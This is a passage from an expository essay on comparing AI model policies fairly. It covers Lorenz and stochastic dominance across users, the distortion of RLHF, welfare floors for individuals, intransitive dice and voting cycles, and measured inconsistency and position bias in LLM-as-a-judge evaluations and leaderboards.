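| (2, 4, 6, 8) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| (3, 5, 7, 9) | 0.75 | 2 | 3.75 | 6 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The equal policy (5, 5, 5, 5) dominates (2, 4, 6, 8), and so does (3, 5, 7, 9), which adds one point to every benefit. But the curves of (5, 5, 5, 5) and (3, 5, 7, 9) cross. The equal policy's curve is higher for the worst-off half, the two meet at 75% of the population, and (3, 5, 7, 9) has the higher mean. The policy that gives everyone 1 now correctly ranks last.

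### The transfer principle

Generalized Lorenz dominance rests on the transfer principle, or Pigou–Dalton principle, from economics. If one person has more than another, moving any amount smaller than the gap from the first to the second is an improvement. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013), in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of (14, 6), which a transfer of 4 turns into (10, 10). A transfer of more than 8, the full gap, would leave the two further apart than before.

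Two transfers turn (2, 4, 6, 8) into (5, 5, 5, 5). One moves 3 points from the user with 8 to the user with 2, and the other moves 1 point from the user with 6 to the user with 4. A "transfer" here means that the new policy serves one user worse and another better by the same amount.

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson connected Lorenz curves to judgments about welfare. He took social welfare to be the sum of u(benefit) over everyone, where u is increasing and concave. He showed that, for two distributions with the same total, the first has a Lorenz curve nowhere below the second's exactly when every such welfare function ranks the first distribution at least as high. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) call this result surprising, because economists had mostly seen the Lorenz curve as a description of inequality with no ethical content. Aaberge et al. (2017) note that Kolm had advanced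 similar ideas in a 1969 paper, which Atkinson learned of only after a journal had accepted his. Shorrocks's *Ranking Income Distributions* (1983) uses the generalized Lorenz curve to extend the result to distributions with different totals.

The mathematics is the same as for second-order dominance over responses, where the concavity of u describes one person's attitude to risk. When the distribution is over people, the concavity expresses a moral view about whose gains matter more, which someone can hold without being averse to risk, and vice versa.

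When curves cross, a decision-maker who needs an answer has to say how much priority the worst-off get. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, do this for recommender systems with a weighted sum of benefits in which a user's weight falls as their rank rises. Such a sum is also a weighted sum of points on the generalized Lorenz curve, and it is the counterpart for people of a spectral risk measure. They prove that maximizing it with strictly decreasing weights always yields a policy that no other policy dominates, and that every undominated policy maximizes some sum of this kind if the system may randomize its recommendations. (Their version of dominance also covers how much exposure each recommended item gets.)

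One choice of weights gives the expected benefit of the worse-off of two users picked at random, which equals the mean multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the most familiar index of inequality. For the four users, this is 3.75 under (2, 4, 6, 8), 5 under (5, 5, 5, 5) and 4.75 under (3, 5, 7, 9). The curves don't rank the last two policies, but these weights narrowly favour the equal one. Somebody who gave the worst-off slightly less priority would choose (3, 5, 7, 9).

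Inequality indices can likewise rank the same distributions differently. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* compares two lists of six incomes with the same mean. The Gini coefficient is higher for the first list (0.282 against 0.280), but one of Atkinson's measures is higher for the second (0.132 against 0.127). Indices with a few basic properties, including respect for transfers, always rank two distributions the same way when one Lorenz curve dominates the other.

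### Policies that act over time

Researchers in reinforcement learning have applied Lorenz dominance to systems that make a sequence of decisions affecting several people. At each step the system chooses an action, and each person receives a reward. The value of a policy is then a list of each person's expected total reward.

The weakest standard for comparing such lists is Pareto dominance, which requires a policy to be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Perny and colleagues recall a theorem that Lorenz dominance is the smallest transitive relation that respects both Pareto dominance and the transfer principle. (Their Lorenz vectors are generalized Lorenz curves without the division by the number of people.) Whenever one list Lorenz-dominates another, a chain of transfers and Pareto improvements turns the worse list into the better one. For example, a transfer turns (12,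 9) into (11, 10), and a Pareto improvement turns that into (11, 11). So anyone who accepts the two principles and transitivity has to accept every Lorenz ranking, but doesn't have to accept any others.

How many policies this eliminates depends on the problem. In one of Perny and colleagues' examples, the system makes a series of two-way choices that divide a fixed total between two people. With ten choices there are 1,024 possible divisions. None Pareto dominates another, but only the two most equal ones, (511, 512) and (512, 511), are Lorenz-optimal, meaning that no available policy Lorenz dominates them.

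A small change to the rewards undoes this. In their other example, each point gained by the worse-off person takes two from the better-off person. With the same number of choices, the options run from (0, 3,072) to (511, 2,050), and all 512 are Lorenz-optimal. That includes the policy that gives one person nothing, because it has the highest total.

Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, let the decision-maker adjust the standard. They sort each list from worst-off to best-off and combine it with its running totals:

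λ × (sorted list) + (1 − λ) × (running totals).

One policy dominates another if its combined list is at least as high at every position and higher in at least one. At λ = 0 this is Lorenz dominance, and at λ = 1 it is first-order dominance across people, which compares the two lists rank by rank. As λ rises, the set of undominated policies grows or stays the same.

With equal totals, (5, 5, 5, 5) stops dominating (2, 4, 6, 8) as soon as λ exceeds 0, because the last position then reflects the best-off user's drop from 8 to 5. If the equal policy gave everyone 5.5 instead, its higher total would make up for that drop until λ reached 4/9. So λ determines how much the total has to rise before a loss at the top is acceptable, and with any λ above 0 the ordering no longer satisfies the full transfer principle.

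Michailidis and colleagues tested their method on planning a public transport line in Xi'an and Amsterdam. They divided each city into two to ten groups by house price and rewarded the system for the share of each group's travel demand that the line served. With ten groups in Xi'an, a method based on Pareto dominance returned more than 60 policies, while the basic Lorenz method returned fewer than ten. The Lorenz policies also did better on total benefit multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, whatever the number of groups, which is roughly what one would expect from a method that searches for equal outcomes. The shorter list matters more in practice, because sixty plans are too many for a city council to discuss.

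### Improvement for every user

Lorenz dominance allows a policy to make some users worse off if others gain enough. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas et al., 2026) proposes a training method that aims to make every user better off. Each user ranks a set of sampled outputs, and the new policy must have at least as high an expected reward as the original under every reward function consistent with that user's ranking. This condition is first-order dominance over outputs, checked separately for each user.

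A change always meets this condition if it moves probability from one output to another that every user ranks at least as high. The method takes the users in random order, finds each one's favourite output, and moves probability to it from outputs that every user ranks lower. It then trains the policy towards the resulting distribution. The method doesn't need to estimate how much any user likes an output.

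Farajzadeh and colleagues tested their method on Point Bot, a simulated navigation task in which a policy applies forces to steer a robot across a flat space to a goal. Two simulated rankers both preferred shorter routes, but one was indifferent to crossing certain grey regions and the other preferred to avoid them. The starting policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both preferences. The researchers compared their method with self-play preference optimization, which learns from pairwise comparisons without a reward function, and with an idealized method that optimized a weighted combination of the two rankers' true rewards.

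| | True rewards | Self-play | Stochastically dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain, ranker 1 | 0.843 | 1.800 | 0.620 |
| Reward gain, ranker 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | 0.438 |
| Gain in the equal mixture of rewards | 0.549 | 1.772 | 1.090 |
| Matching score, ranker 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Matching score, ranker 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Win rate, ranker 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
| Win rate, ranker 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

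The gains are in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward. For the matching score, the researchers took 100 routes from the new policy and 100 from the starting policy, and counted how many they could pair off so that the ranker ranked the new route higher in every pair. A score of 100% means the new sample dominates the starting one.

Only the stochastically dominant method helped both rankers. Self-play helped ranker 1 far more but made ranker 2 worse off. A pooled win rate would hardly have shown this difference, because the two rankers' win rates average 68.7% for self-play and 70.7% for the stochastically dominant method. But self-play scored higher on the equal mixture of rewards, 1.772 to 1.090.

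Two samples of 100 routes from the same policy would have an average matching score of about 92%, so 98.8% is less impressive than it looks. The reward gain and win rate are better evidence that ranker 2 benefited. The 41.0% score for self-play is far too low to be due to chance.

This three-page paper tests the method with two simulated rankers on one task, without a language model or error bars. It shows that the method can work as designed when two people agree about most things and disagree about one, but not how well it would work with thousands of users. If rankings were independent and random, two users would agree about half of all pairs of outputs, but ten users would all agree about only one pair in 512. Real users agree much more than that, especially about terrible responses, so the method might still remove those, but it would have trouble changing much else.

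### Average utility and its limits

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines a weaker requirement, which is that standard training produce a policy with high average utility across users who disagree. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 3 means it might achieve only a third of it.

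In their model, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and users choose between responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a parameter β that makes choices more decisive as it grows. Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5 and 9.2% of users get utility 1 from response a and 0 from every other response, while the rest get 0 from a and 0.04 from every other response. The minority almost always chooses a and the majority slightly favours the alternatives, so a wins 50% of comparisons. No method that sees only one anonymous choice per user can then distinguish a from the alternatives, even though a's average utility is 0.092 and each alternative's is 0.036.

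Gölz and colleagues show that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 (about 2.5 at β = 5) when there are many possible responses. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted alternative, achieves this bound. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a worse but finite guarantee (about 6.4 at β = 5) when nothing limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. When such a limit binds, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of model to users' votes, so the language model it ranks first could also have much lower average utility than one ranked below it.

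The exponential result depends on an unusual mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting policy produces. In the example behind it, people mostly compare responses with an alternative that the starting policy almost never produces. The reward model learns how two other responses fare against that alternative and gets their order wrong, and the final policy has to choose between those two. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analysed a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. They found that its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times a measure of the mismatch. If the preference data come from the starting policy, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. These results are much more reassuring about RLHF than the earlier paper, which Haghtalab also co-wrote.

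But low distortion doesn't show how utility is distributed across users. In the example with β = 5, the policy with the highest average always gives response a, which leaves more than 90% of users with nothing. Always giving any other response gives the majority a little and the minority nothing. The generalized Lorenz curves cross, so Lorenz dominance can't rank these policies, and I don't think the average is enough to decide which is better.

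### Floors for individuals

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep the average as the goal but add explicit limits on harm. They measure each person's welfare as the utility the model gives them minus the utility they would get from a coin flip between two candidate responses, so any constant in a person's utility cancels out. They then maximize weighted total welfare subject to a floor for every individual. With a floor of zero, nobody may do worse than under the coin flips.

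The best policy under the floors also maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare with the floors removed. The sum gives extra weight to people who would otherwise have fallen below their floor.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied this to Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between language-model responses, and estimated separate preferences for 2,387 annotators. Some annotators were worse off than under coin flips when the model maximized total welfare, when it used RLHF, and when it followed a randomly chosen person's preferences. Floors removed these losses, but mean welfare fell further as the floors became stricter. Most of that decrease came from a small number of annotators whose floors were binding.

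These few people deserve a closer look before anyone redesigns a model around them. Some may hold minority values that the majority overrides. Others may have misread the instructions or clicked carelessly, and fitting a preference model to their choices doesn't distinguish between these cases. The framework also assumes that utility is a linear function of a response's features, of which there are 15 here. "Harm" in this experiment means getting the less preferred of two responses too often, which is very different from getting bad medical advice.

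### Does it matter who gains and who loses?

Lorenz dominance treats people as interchangeable. It ranks (2, 8) and (8, 2) equally, so switching from one policy to the other counts as no change, even though one user loses 6 points. The transfer principle already contains most of this assumption. For example, transferring 7 points from the first person to the second turns (14, 6) into (7, 13). This counts as an improvement under the principle because the gap shrinks from 8 to 6, but the first person loses half of what they had and the two people nearly swap outcomes.

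First-order dominance across people makes the same assumption. Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, shows that it is equivalent to a principle of justice due to Suppes and Sen, under which one distribution is better than another if everyone could gain after some reassignment of people to positions. Saposnik also shows that the undominated distributions under this order are the same as the Pareto-optimal ones only under a symmetry condition called "equal opportunity". The two sets coincide, for instance, if for every available policy there is another that swaps any two people's benefits. Real models don't allow such swaps. A developer whose training data are mostly in English can't produce a model that serves Swahili speakers as well as the current one serves English speakers.

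Anonymity is easiest to defend when a developer is choosing a policy for users it doesn't know yet. Nobody has a prior claim to the 8 in (2, 4, 6, 8), and a user who might turn out to be any of the four has no reason to care who gets which number. Anyone who objects that the user with 8 would lose under (5, 5, 5, 5) is assuming that the unequal policy is the proper starting point.

Equalizing benefits is harder to defend in an update to a model that people already rely on. A user whose benefit drops from 8 to 5 may have built their work around the old model, and the users who gain won't compensate them. The list of benefits also leaves out the rest of people's lives. If a user with a benefit of 8 is disabled and depends on the model to read their post, while a user with a benefit of 2 is a programmer with plenty of other tools, then equalizing their benefits from the model makes their lives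 less equal.

Giving every user a veto goes too far in the other direction. Farajzadeh and colleagues' condition protects each user against losses relative to the starting policy, so if that policy serves one group badly, the condition rules out any improvement for that group that leaves another even slightly worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a compromise they call public spirit, in which a person accepts a loss if it produces enough benefit for society. A parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets how large a loss a person accepts for a given benefit. At γ = 0 nobody may lose relative to a reference policy, and at γ = 0.1 a person may lose up to one ninth of the gain in average welfare.

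For ordinary differences in quality, I think anonymity is a reasonable default, provided that evaluators also report how each group's benefit changed. For serious harms, a floor for each individual is more appropriate, because a benefit to one person doesn't make up for an injury to another. Both approaches need scores that are comparable across users. A reward model fitted to one person's choices has an arbitrary constant, just as it has for each prompt, so adding 10 points to all of that person's scores fits their choices equally well but can change who counts as worst off.

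## Why pairwise win rates can form cycles, and how often they do

Head-to-head win rates avoid the arbitrary constants in reward scores, but they can form a cycle in which one policy beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Such a cycle leaves an evaluator without a ranking. It can come from the shapes of the outcome distributions, from prompts that favour different policies, or from a judge with inconsistent preferences.

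### Dice that beat one another in a circle

Suppose three policies produce scores like rolls of three six-sided dice, with each number on two faces:

- A: 2, 4, 9
- B: 1, 6, 8
- C: 3, 5, 7

*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (Hazła, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) gives this set as a simple example. Rolling A against B gives nine equally likely pairs of numbers. A's 9 beats all three of B's numbers, and its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1, so A wins five of the nine pairs, a probability of 55.6%. B beats C and C beats A with the same 5/9 probability, although all three dice average 5. The cycle occurs even though no judge has made a mistake and the scores are exact.

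The tail averages rank the dice differently.

| Worst share of outcomes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three policies have the same overall average, but C has the highest average over any smaller share of worst outcomes. C therefore dominates both A and B at second order, yet B wins most of its contests against C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the higher average over the worst third of outcomes and B has the higher average over the worst two thirds.

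First-order dominance can't rank any two of these dice, or any two policies in a cycle of three with independent scores. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. B can't dominate A, because a policy never wins more than half its contests against one that dominates it. A can't dominate B either, because A's win rate against C would then be at least as high as B's, which is above 50%, and A would beat C. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs.

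The cycle is possible because the utility function changes with the opponent. Ranking the dice by their win rates against one fixed die could not produce a cycle, but A has the highest win rate against B, B has the highest against C, and C has the highest against A.

### The strongest possible cycles

In a cycle of three policies with independent scores, the lowest of the three win rates can't exceed 61.8%, the inverse of the golden ratio. These policies reach the limit:

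- a steady policy that always scores 6;
- a risky policy that scores 7 with probability 0.618 and 0 otherwise;
- a riskier policy that scores 8 with probability 0.382 and 1 otherwise.

The three policies form a cycle in which each beats the next 61.8% of the time. The risky policy beats the steady one whenever the risky policy scores 7, and the steady policy beats the riskier one whenever the riskier policy scores 1. The riskier policy beats the risky one when it scores 8, which happens 38.2% of the time, or when it scores 1 and the risky policy scores 0, which happens another 23.6% of the time. The steady policy has a mean score of 6, compared with 4.33 for the risky policy and 3.67 for the riskier one. It also has second-order stochastic dominance over both, so every risk-averse person can agree that it is the best of the three, even though this cycle is the strongest possible.

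Longer cycles can be stronger. Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2016), in *Intransitive Dice*, trace the idea to a 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła and describe four dice that the statistician Bradley Efron invented in the 1960s:

| Die | Faces | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.67 |
| E2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| E3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 3.33 |
| E4 | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3 |

Each die beats the next with probability 2/3, and E4 beats E1 with the same probability. Trybuła's equations show that the lowest win probability in a cycle of four cannot exceed 2/3. This limit rises with the number of policies in the cycle but always stays below 75%.

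With independent scores, a cycle also requires at least one lopsided distribution. If every policy's scores were symmetric around their mean, as normally distributed scores are, the difference between two policies' scores would be symmetric too. Only the policy with the higher mean could then win more than half the time, and ranking policies by their means can't produce a cycle. Policies with rare disasters have lopsided distributions, so this argument doesn't rule out cycles among them.

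### How often random dice form cycles

To find out how unusual these dice are, Conrey and colleagues listed all 32 ways to number a six-sided die with whole numbers from 1 to 6 that add up to 21, the total on an ordinary die. They then took every ordered triple in which the first die beats the second and the second beats the third. The first die beat the third in 1,756 of these triples, lost in 1,731 and tied in 930, so the first two results were almost no help in predicting whether it would beat the third or lose to it.

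Polymath (2022), an open online collaboration of mathematicians, studied dice with n faces in *The Probability That a Random Triple of Dice Is Transitive*. The faces are numbered at random from 1 to n, except that every die must have the same total. The paper proves that if A beats B and B beats C, the chance that A beats C approaches one half as n grows. The share of triples that form cycles therefore approaches one quarter.

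The proof first shows that almost every die beats about half of the others. For a fixed die A, B's margin over A is a sum with one term for each of B's faces. Because B's faces are random apart from their total, this sum behaves like a normal variable centred on zero, so B is as likely to win as to lose. The share of triples that form cycles then follows from counting how many others each die beats. This share is small when some dice beat nearly all the others and some beat almost none, and it reaches its maximum of one quarter when every die wins half its contests.

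This result depends on drawing the faces from a uniform distribution. Hazła and colleagues drew them from other continuous distributions, still requiring all the dice to have the same mean. Under mild conditions, cycles then become vanishingly rare as the number of faces grows. This is because the winner is almost always the die with the higher average of F(face), where F is the CDF of the distribution that supplies the faces, so F acts as a single utility function for every contest. For the uniform distribution, F is a straight line, so dice with equal means also have equal averages of F, and only small irregularities decide the winner.

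Equal totals matter just as much. When Conrey and colleagues let the totals vary, they found only three cycles in 1,000 random triples of 50-sided dice. Two language models rarely have exactly the same mean score, and judges rarely spread their grades evenly over the scale, so evaluators should expect far fewer than a quarter of triples to form cycles.

### Prompts that favour different policies

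Here are three policies that each give one response to each of three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Y beats X on prompts 1 and 2, X beats Z on prompts 2 and 3, and Z beats Y on prompts 1 and 3, so the win rates form a cycle in which each policy beats another on two thirds of the prompts. The cycle appears only when the policies are compared prompt by prompt. All three have the same outcome distribution, so they are equal under every dominance order, and independent draws from their pooled scores give win rates of exactly 50%.

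This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with prompts in place of voters. The scores on each prompt rank the policies consistently, but the majority preferences across prompts form a cycle. The cycle in the table is as strong as a cycle of three can be in paired comparisons. Because the scores put the policies in order on any single prompt, at most two of the three can beat the next policy in the cycle, so the three win rates can't average more than two thirds. Longer cycles can be stronger. In a cycle of 100 policies, each could beat the next on 99% of prompts.

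If the prompts are interchangeable, the cycle is harmless. If prompt 1 matters far more than the others, Z is probably the best choice. Counting wins can't distinguish these cases because it weights every prompt equally.

How often voting produces a cycle depends on how much the voters have in common. Hazła and colleagues report the standard results for a large number of voters who rank the candidates at random. One candidate beats all the others about 91% of the time when there are three candidates, but only 51% of the time when there are ten. With three candidates, the figure drops to 75% when every head-to-head vote is nearly tied. When models are compared, the prompts act as the voters, and their rankings are not random because a much stronger model gives the better answer to most prompts. Cycles are therefore less likely among models of clearly different strength.

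### A judge that contradicts itself

Even when the prompt and responses are fixed, a judge may prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can result from random noise or from position bias, a tendency to favour the response that comes first (or last) in the judge's instructions. A judge may also change its criteria, rewarding accuracy in one comparison and brevity in another. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) compares human preferences to a board game in which higher-ranked pieces normally capture lower-ranked ones, but three particular pieces can capture one another in a loop.

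*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's choices may come from several orderings, each of them consistent. If the model ranks the items differently on different runs, pooling the runs can produce a cycle, as with X, Y and Z. A judge that seems incoherent would then be like a small group of voters who each have a consistent ranking.

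An evaluator can prevent these cycles by having the judge grade each response separately and comparing the average grades. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave each response a distribution of grades, using the probability that the judge assigned to each grade from 1 to 9. Comparing how often one response's grade exceeds the other's can still produce a cycle, just as with dice. With GPT-4o as the judge, comparing averages picked the response people preferred in 88.0% of pairs on one benchmark and 83.2% on another, while the second method did so in 87.8% and 83.3%. Using averages therefore avoids cycles with almost no loss of accuracy.

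### How often judges are inconsistent

The most detailed measurements come from Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against a fixed baseline, and had two OpenAI models judge the responses. For each instruction, they checked whether each judge's preferences among three models' responses were consistent.

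GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, was inconsistent on about 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in strength and on 8% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21–23% of instructions whichever models it compared, which is not much better than the 25% cycle rate from choosing the winner of each pair at random. Position bias affected over 96% of the instructions GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

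For the stronger judge, running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results produced 17–44% fewer inconsistent triples than choosing one order at random. Some inconsistency remained even on instructions where the order did not affect GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse. A checklist of criteria helped slightly.

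Both judges date from 2023, but newer ones are not necessarily more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. GPT-4o's judgments formed cycles 4.7% of the time, compared with 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, which are both later models. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that inconsistency is common, differs between models and tasks, and gets worse with weaker judges and with items of similar quality.

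### How often whole models form cycles

Inconsistent verdicts on single prompts mostly disappear when evaluators average over many prompts. If a judge is inconsistent on one prompt in twenty, its verdicts on the other nineteen usually determine the result. Xu and colleagues calculated win rates between all pairs of 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and found no cycles when the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders. When it saw each pair only once, in a random order, a few cycles appeared.

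Rankings still depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. Only 20% of the models held the same position in every ranking, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Xu and colleagues attribute this dependence to the judge's inconsistency, but rankings can also change with the baseline when the judge is perfectly consistent, as they did for the example policies S, R and M when the constant baseline rose from 5 to 6.

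People's votes show a similar pattern. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analysed 15,001 decisive votes there on 32 models and found that 4.2% of the variation in the results was cyclic, meaning that no assignment of one score per model could reproduce it. Noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of models from the same website and found that GPT-4 beat all the others, so the best model was clear even though the results as a whole didn't fit a single ordering.

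Games need no judge, because the rules decide who wins. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models play 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles debate whom to vote out. One model scored a win over another whenever it got the better result in the same game. The full set of results contained no cycles. Elo ratings, a count of how many opponents each model beats, and a voting rule called Ranked Pairs all put the models in the same order.

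Resampling the games with replacement shows how stable this result is. Samples as large as the original contained 0.047 cycles on average, while samples of 1,000 games contained about two. The same eight models can therefore appear to form cycles in a small evaluation and show a clean ranking in a large one. An evaluator who finds a cycle should resample the data before looking for a deeper explanation.

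### Metrics as voters

One recent result seems to contradict all this. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Their voters were neither prompts nor judges but metrics, such as accuracy and running time. On formal logic, for example, three models had these results:

| | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Length in bytes |
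|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

The figure of 51 subjects is weak evidence of how common such cycles are, because Gordienko and colleagues counted a subject if they found even one cycle. They searched every choice of three metrics from a list of six, and every trio of models with complete data. With about 22 models, that allows up to about 30,000 chances to find a cycle in each subject.

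A second experiment in the same paper, covering 198,702 combinations of subject, models and metrics, gives a better idea of how often cycles occur. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the combinations, compared with 66.64% expected from random rankings. The share was 100% with three accuracy metrics and 80.84% with one accuracy metric and two measures of efficiency. Cycles appear when the metrics measure things that trade off against each other, here accuracy and efficiency, and a majority vote among three metrics is a poor way to settle that trade-off. For someone who needs correct logic, GPT-4's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy should count for more than GPT-3.5's slightly faster and shorter answers.

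Ranking models by their average rank across metrics prevents cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. This method gives the same ranking as mean win rate. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one choice of added model reversed the order of two of the original 15.

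### Round-robin tournaments

Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other. The evaluator then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Each model i gets a score βᵢ, and the fit chooses the scores that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising

Σ Wᵢⱼ ln[ 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)) ],

where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. If the judge gives a 70% preference instead of a verdict, it counts as 0.7 of a win.

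When Bradley–Terry scores are fitted by maximum likelihood, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair meets equally often, models with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as a ranking by average win rate against the other models. This ranking cannot contain cycles, but adding new models can change the order of the existing ones, because each model is compared with the whole field.

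In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the tournament improved slightly on the fixed baseline. They compared each method's ranking of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's, using the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. With both methods corrected for judges' preference for long answers, the correlation was 82.1% for the fixed baseline and 86.3% for the tournament, a difference of four pairs out of 190. The length correction had a much larger effect. Without it, the fixed baseline's correlation was 63.2%, with 18 fewer pairs in agreement.

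A full tournament also requires many comparisons, because it compares each new model with every existing one. Xu and colleagues reduce the number by matching a new model with opponents close to its estimated strength, as Swiss-system chess tournaments do. A model joining a leaderboard of 20 then needs about five opponents instead of 20, and the rankings are nearly as good.

The choice of ranking method can still matter when comparing a few closely matched models. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranked four models on a task about Japanese companies' statements to investors. Bradley–Terry, average rank and Ranked Pairs agreed when using three reliable metrics, but differed on the closest pair after two weak metrics were added.

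### What a single fitted score leaves out

A Bradley–Terry fit gives dice A, B and C identical scores, because each wins 50% of its contests on average. It therefore predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, but the true rates are 55.6% and 44.4%. The scores also don't show that C dominates the other two. Likewise, the steady policy that always scores 6 gets the same fitted score as the two risky policies it dominates.

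Real models deviate less from the Bradley–Terry fit. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo beat GPT-4o 50% of the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the observed rate was 72%. Publishing the pairwise win rates alongside the scores lets readers see such gaps.

Scores fitted to wins also leave out margins of victory. In Game Arena's poker matches, Grok 4 had the third-highest winnings of ten models but a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It made much of its money from large wins in favourable match-ups, such as the one against GPT-5 mini, where it had a 90% win rate.

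Evaluators don't have to force a complete ranking when there is a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats all the others and, if none does, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets, comparing seven conventional machine-learning methods on accuracy and two measures of running time. Majority voting gave a complete ranking on 40 datasets and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, it narrowed the seven methods to a smaller group.

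### How much weight the objection bears

Cycles are a weak reason to reject win rates for comparing whole models. They rarely appear when evaluators run thousands of comparisons and show each pair of responses in both orders, and those that do appear usually involve nearly tied models. Whichever of these models the evaluator chooses, the others beat it only narrowly. The exceptions are comparisons that involve specialised models or conflicting metrics, where the evaluator needs to decide which prompts or metrics matter more.

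Cycles matter more when a developer compares each new model only with its predecessor. Suppose a developer starts with die E3, replaces it with E2, and then replaces E2 with E1. Each new die wins two thirds of its contests with the one it replaces. After these two apparent improvements, the mean has fallen from 3.33 to 2.67, and E1 would lose to the original E3 in five contests out of nine. Real updates seldom go wrong in this way, but testing each candidate against several earlier versions takes little effort and would reveal the decline, as would checking the mean.

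A more serious objection to win rates is that they can favour a dominated policy even without a cycle, as they favour R over S. A leaderboard without cycles can therefore still rank policies in an order that no risk-averse person would accept.

Exact dominance can't form cycles, because if one curve is nowhere below a second, and the second is nowhere below a third, the first is nowhere below the third. Some relaxed versions of dominance don't have this property.

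## When neither policy dominates

Neither first-order nor second-order dominance can rank policies S and M. S always scores 6, while M scores 7 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest, so M has the higher mean but the lower worst score. The table compares their integrated quantile curves.

| Worst share p | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve for S | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
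| Curve for M | 0 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 6.65 |
| Tail average of S | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tail average of M | 0 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.65 |

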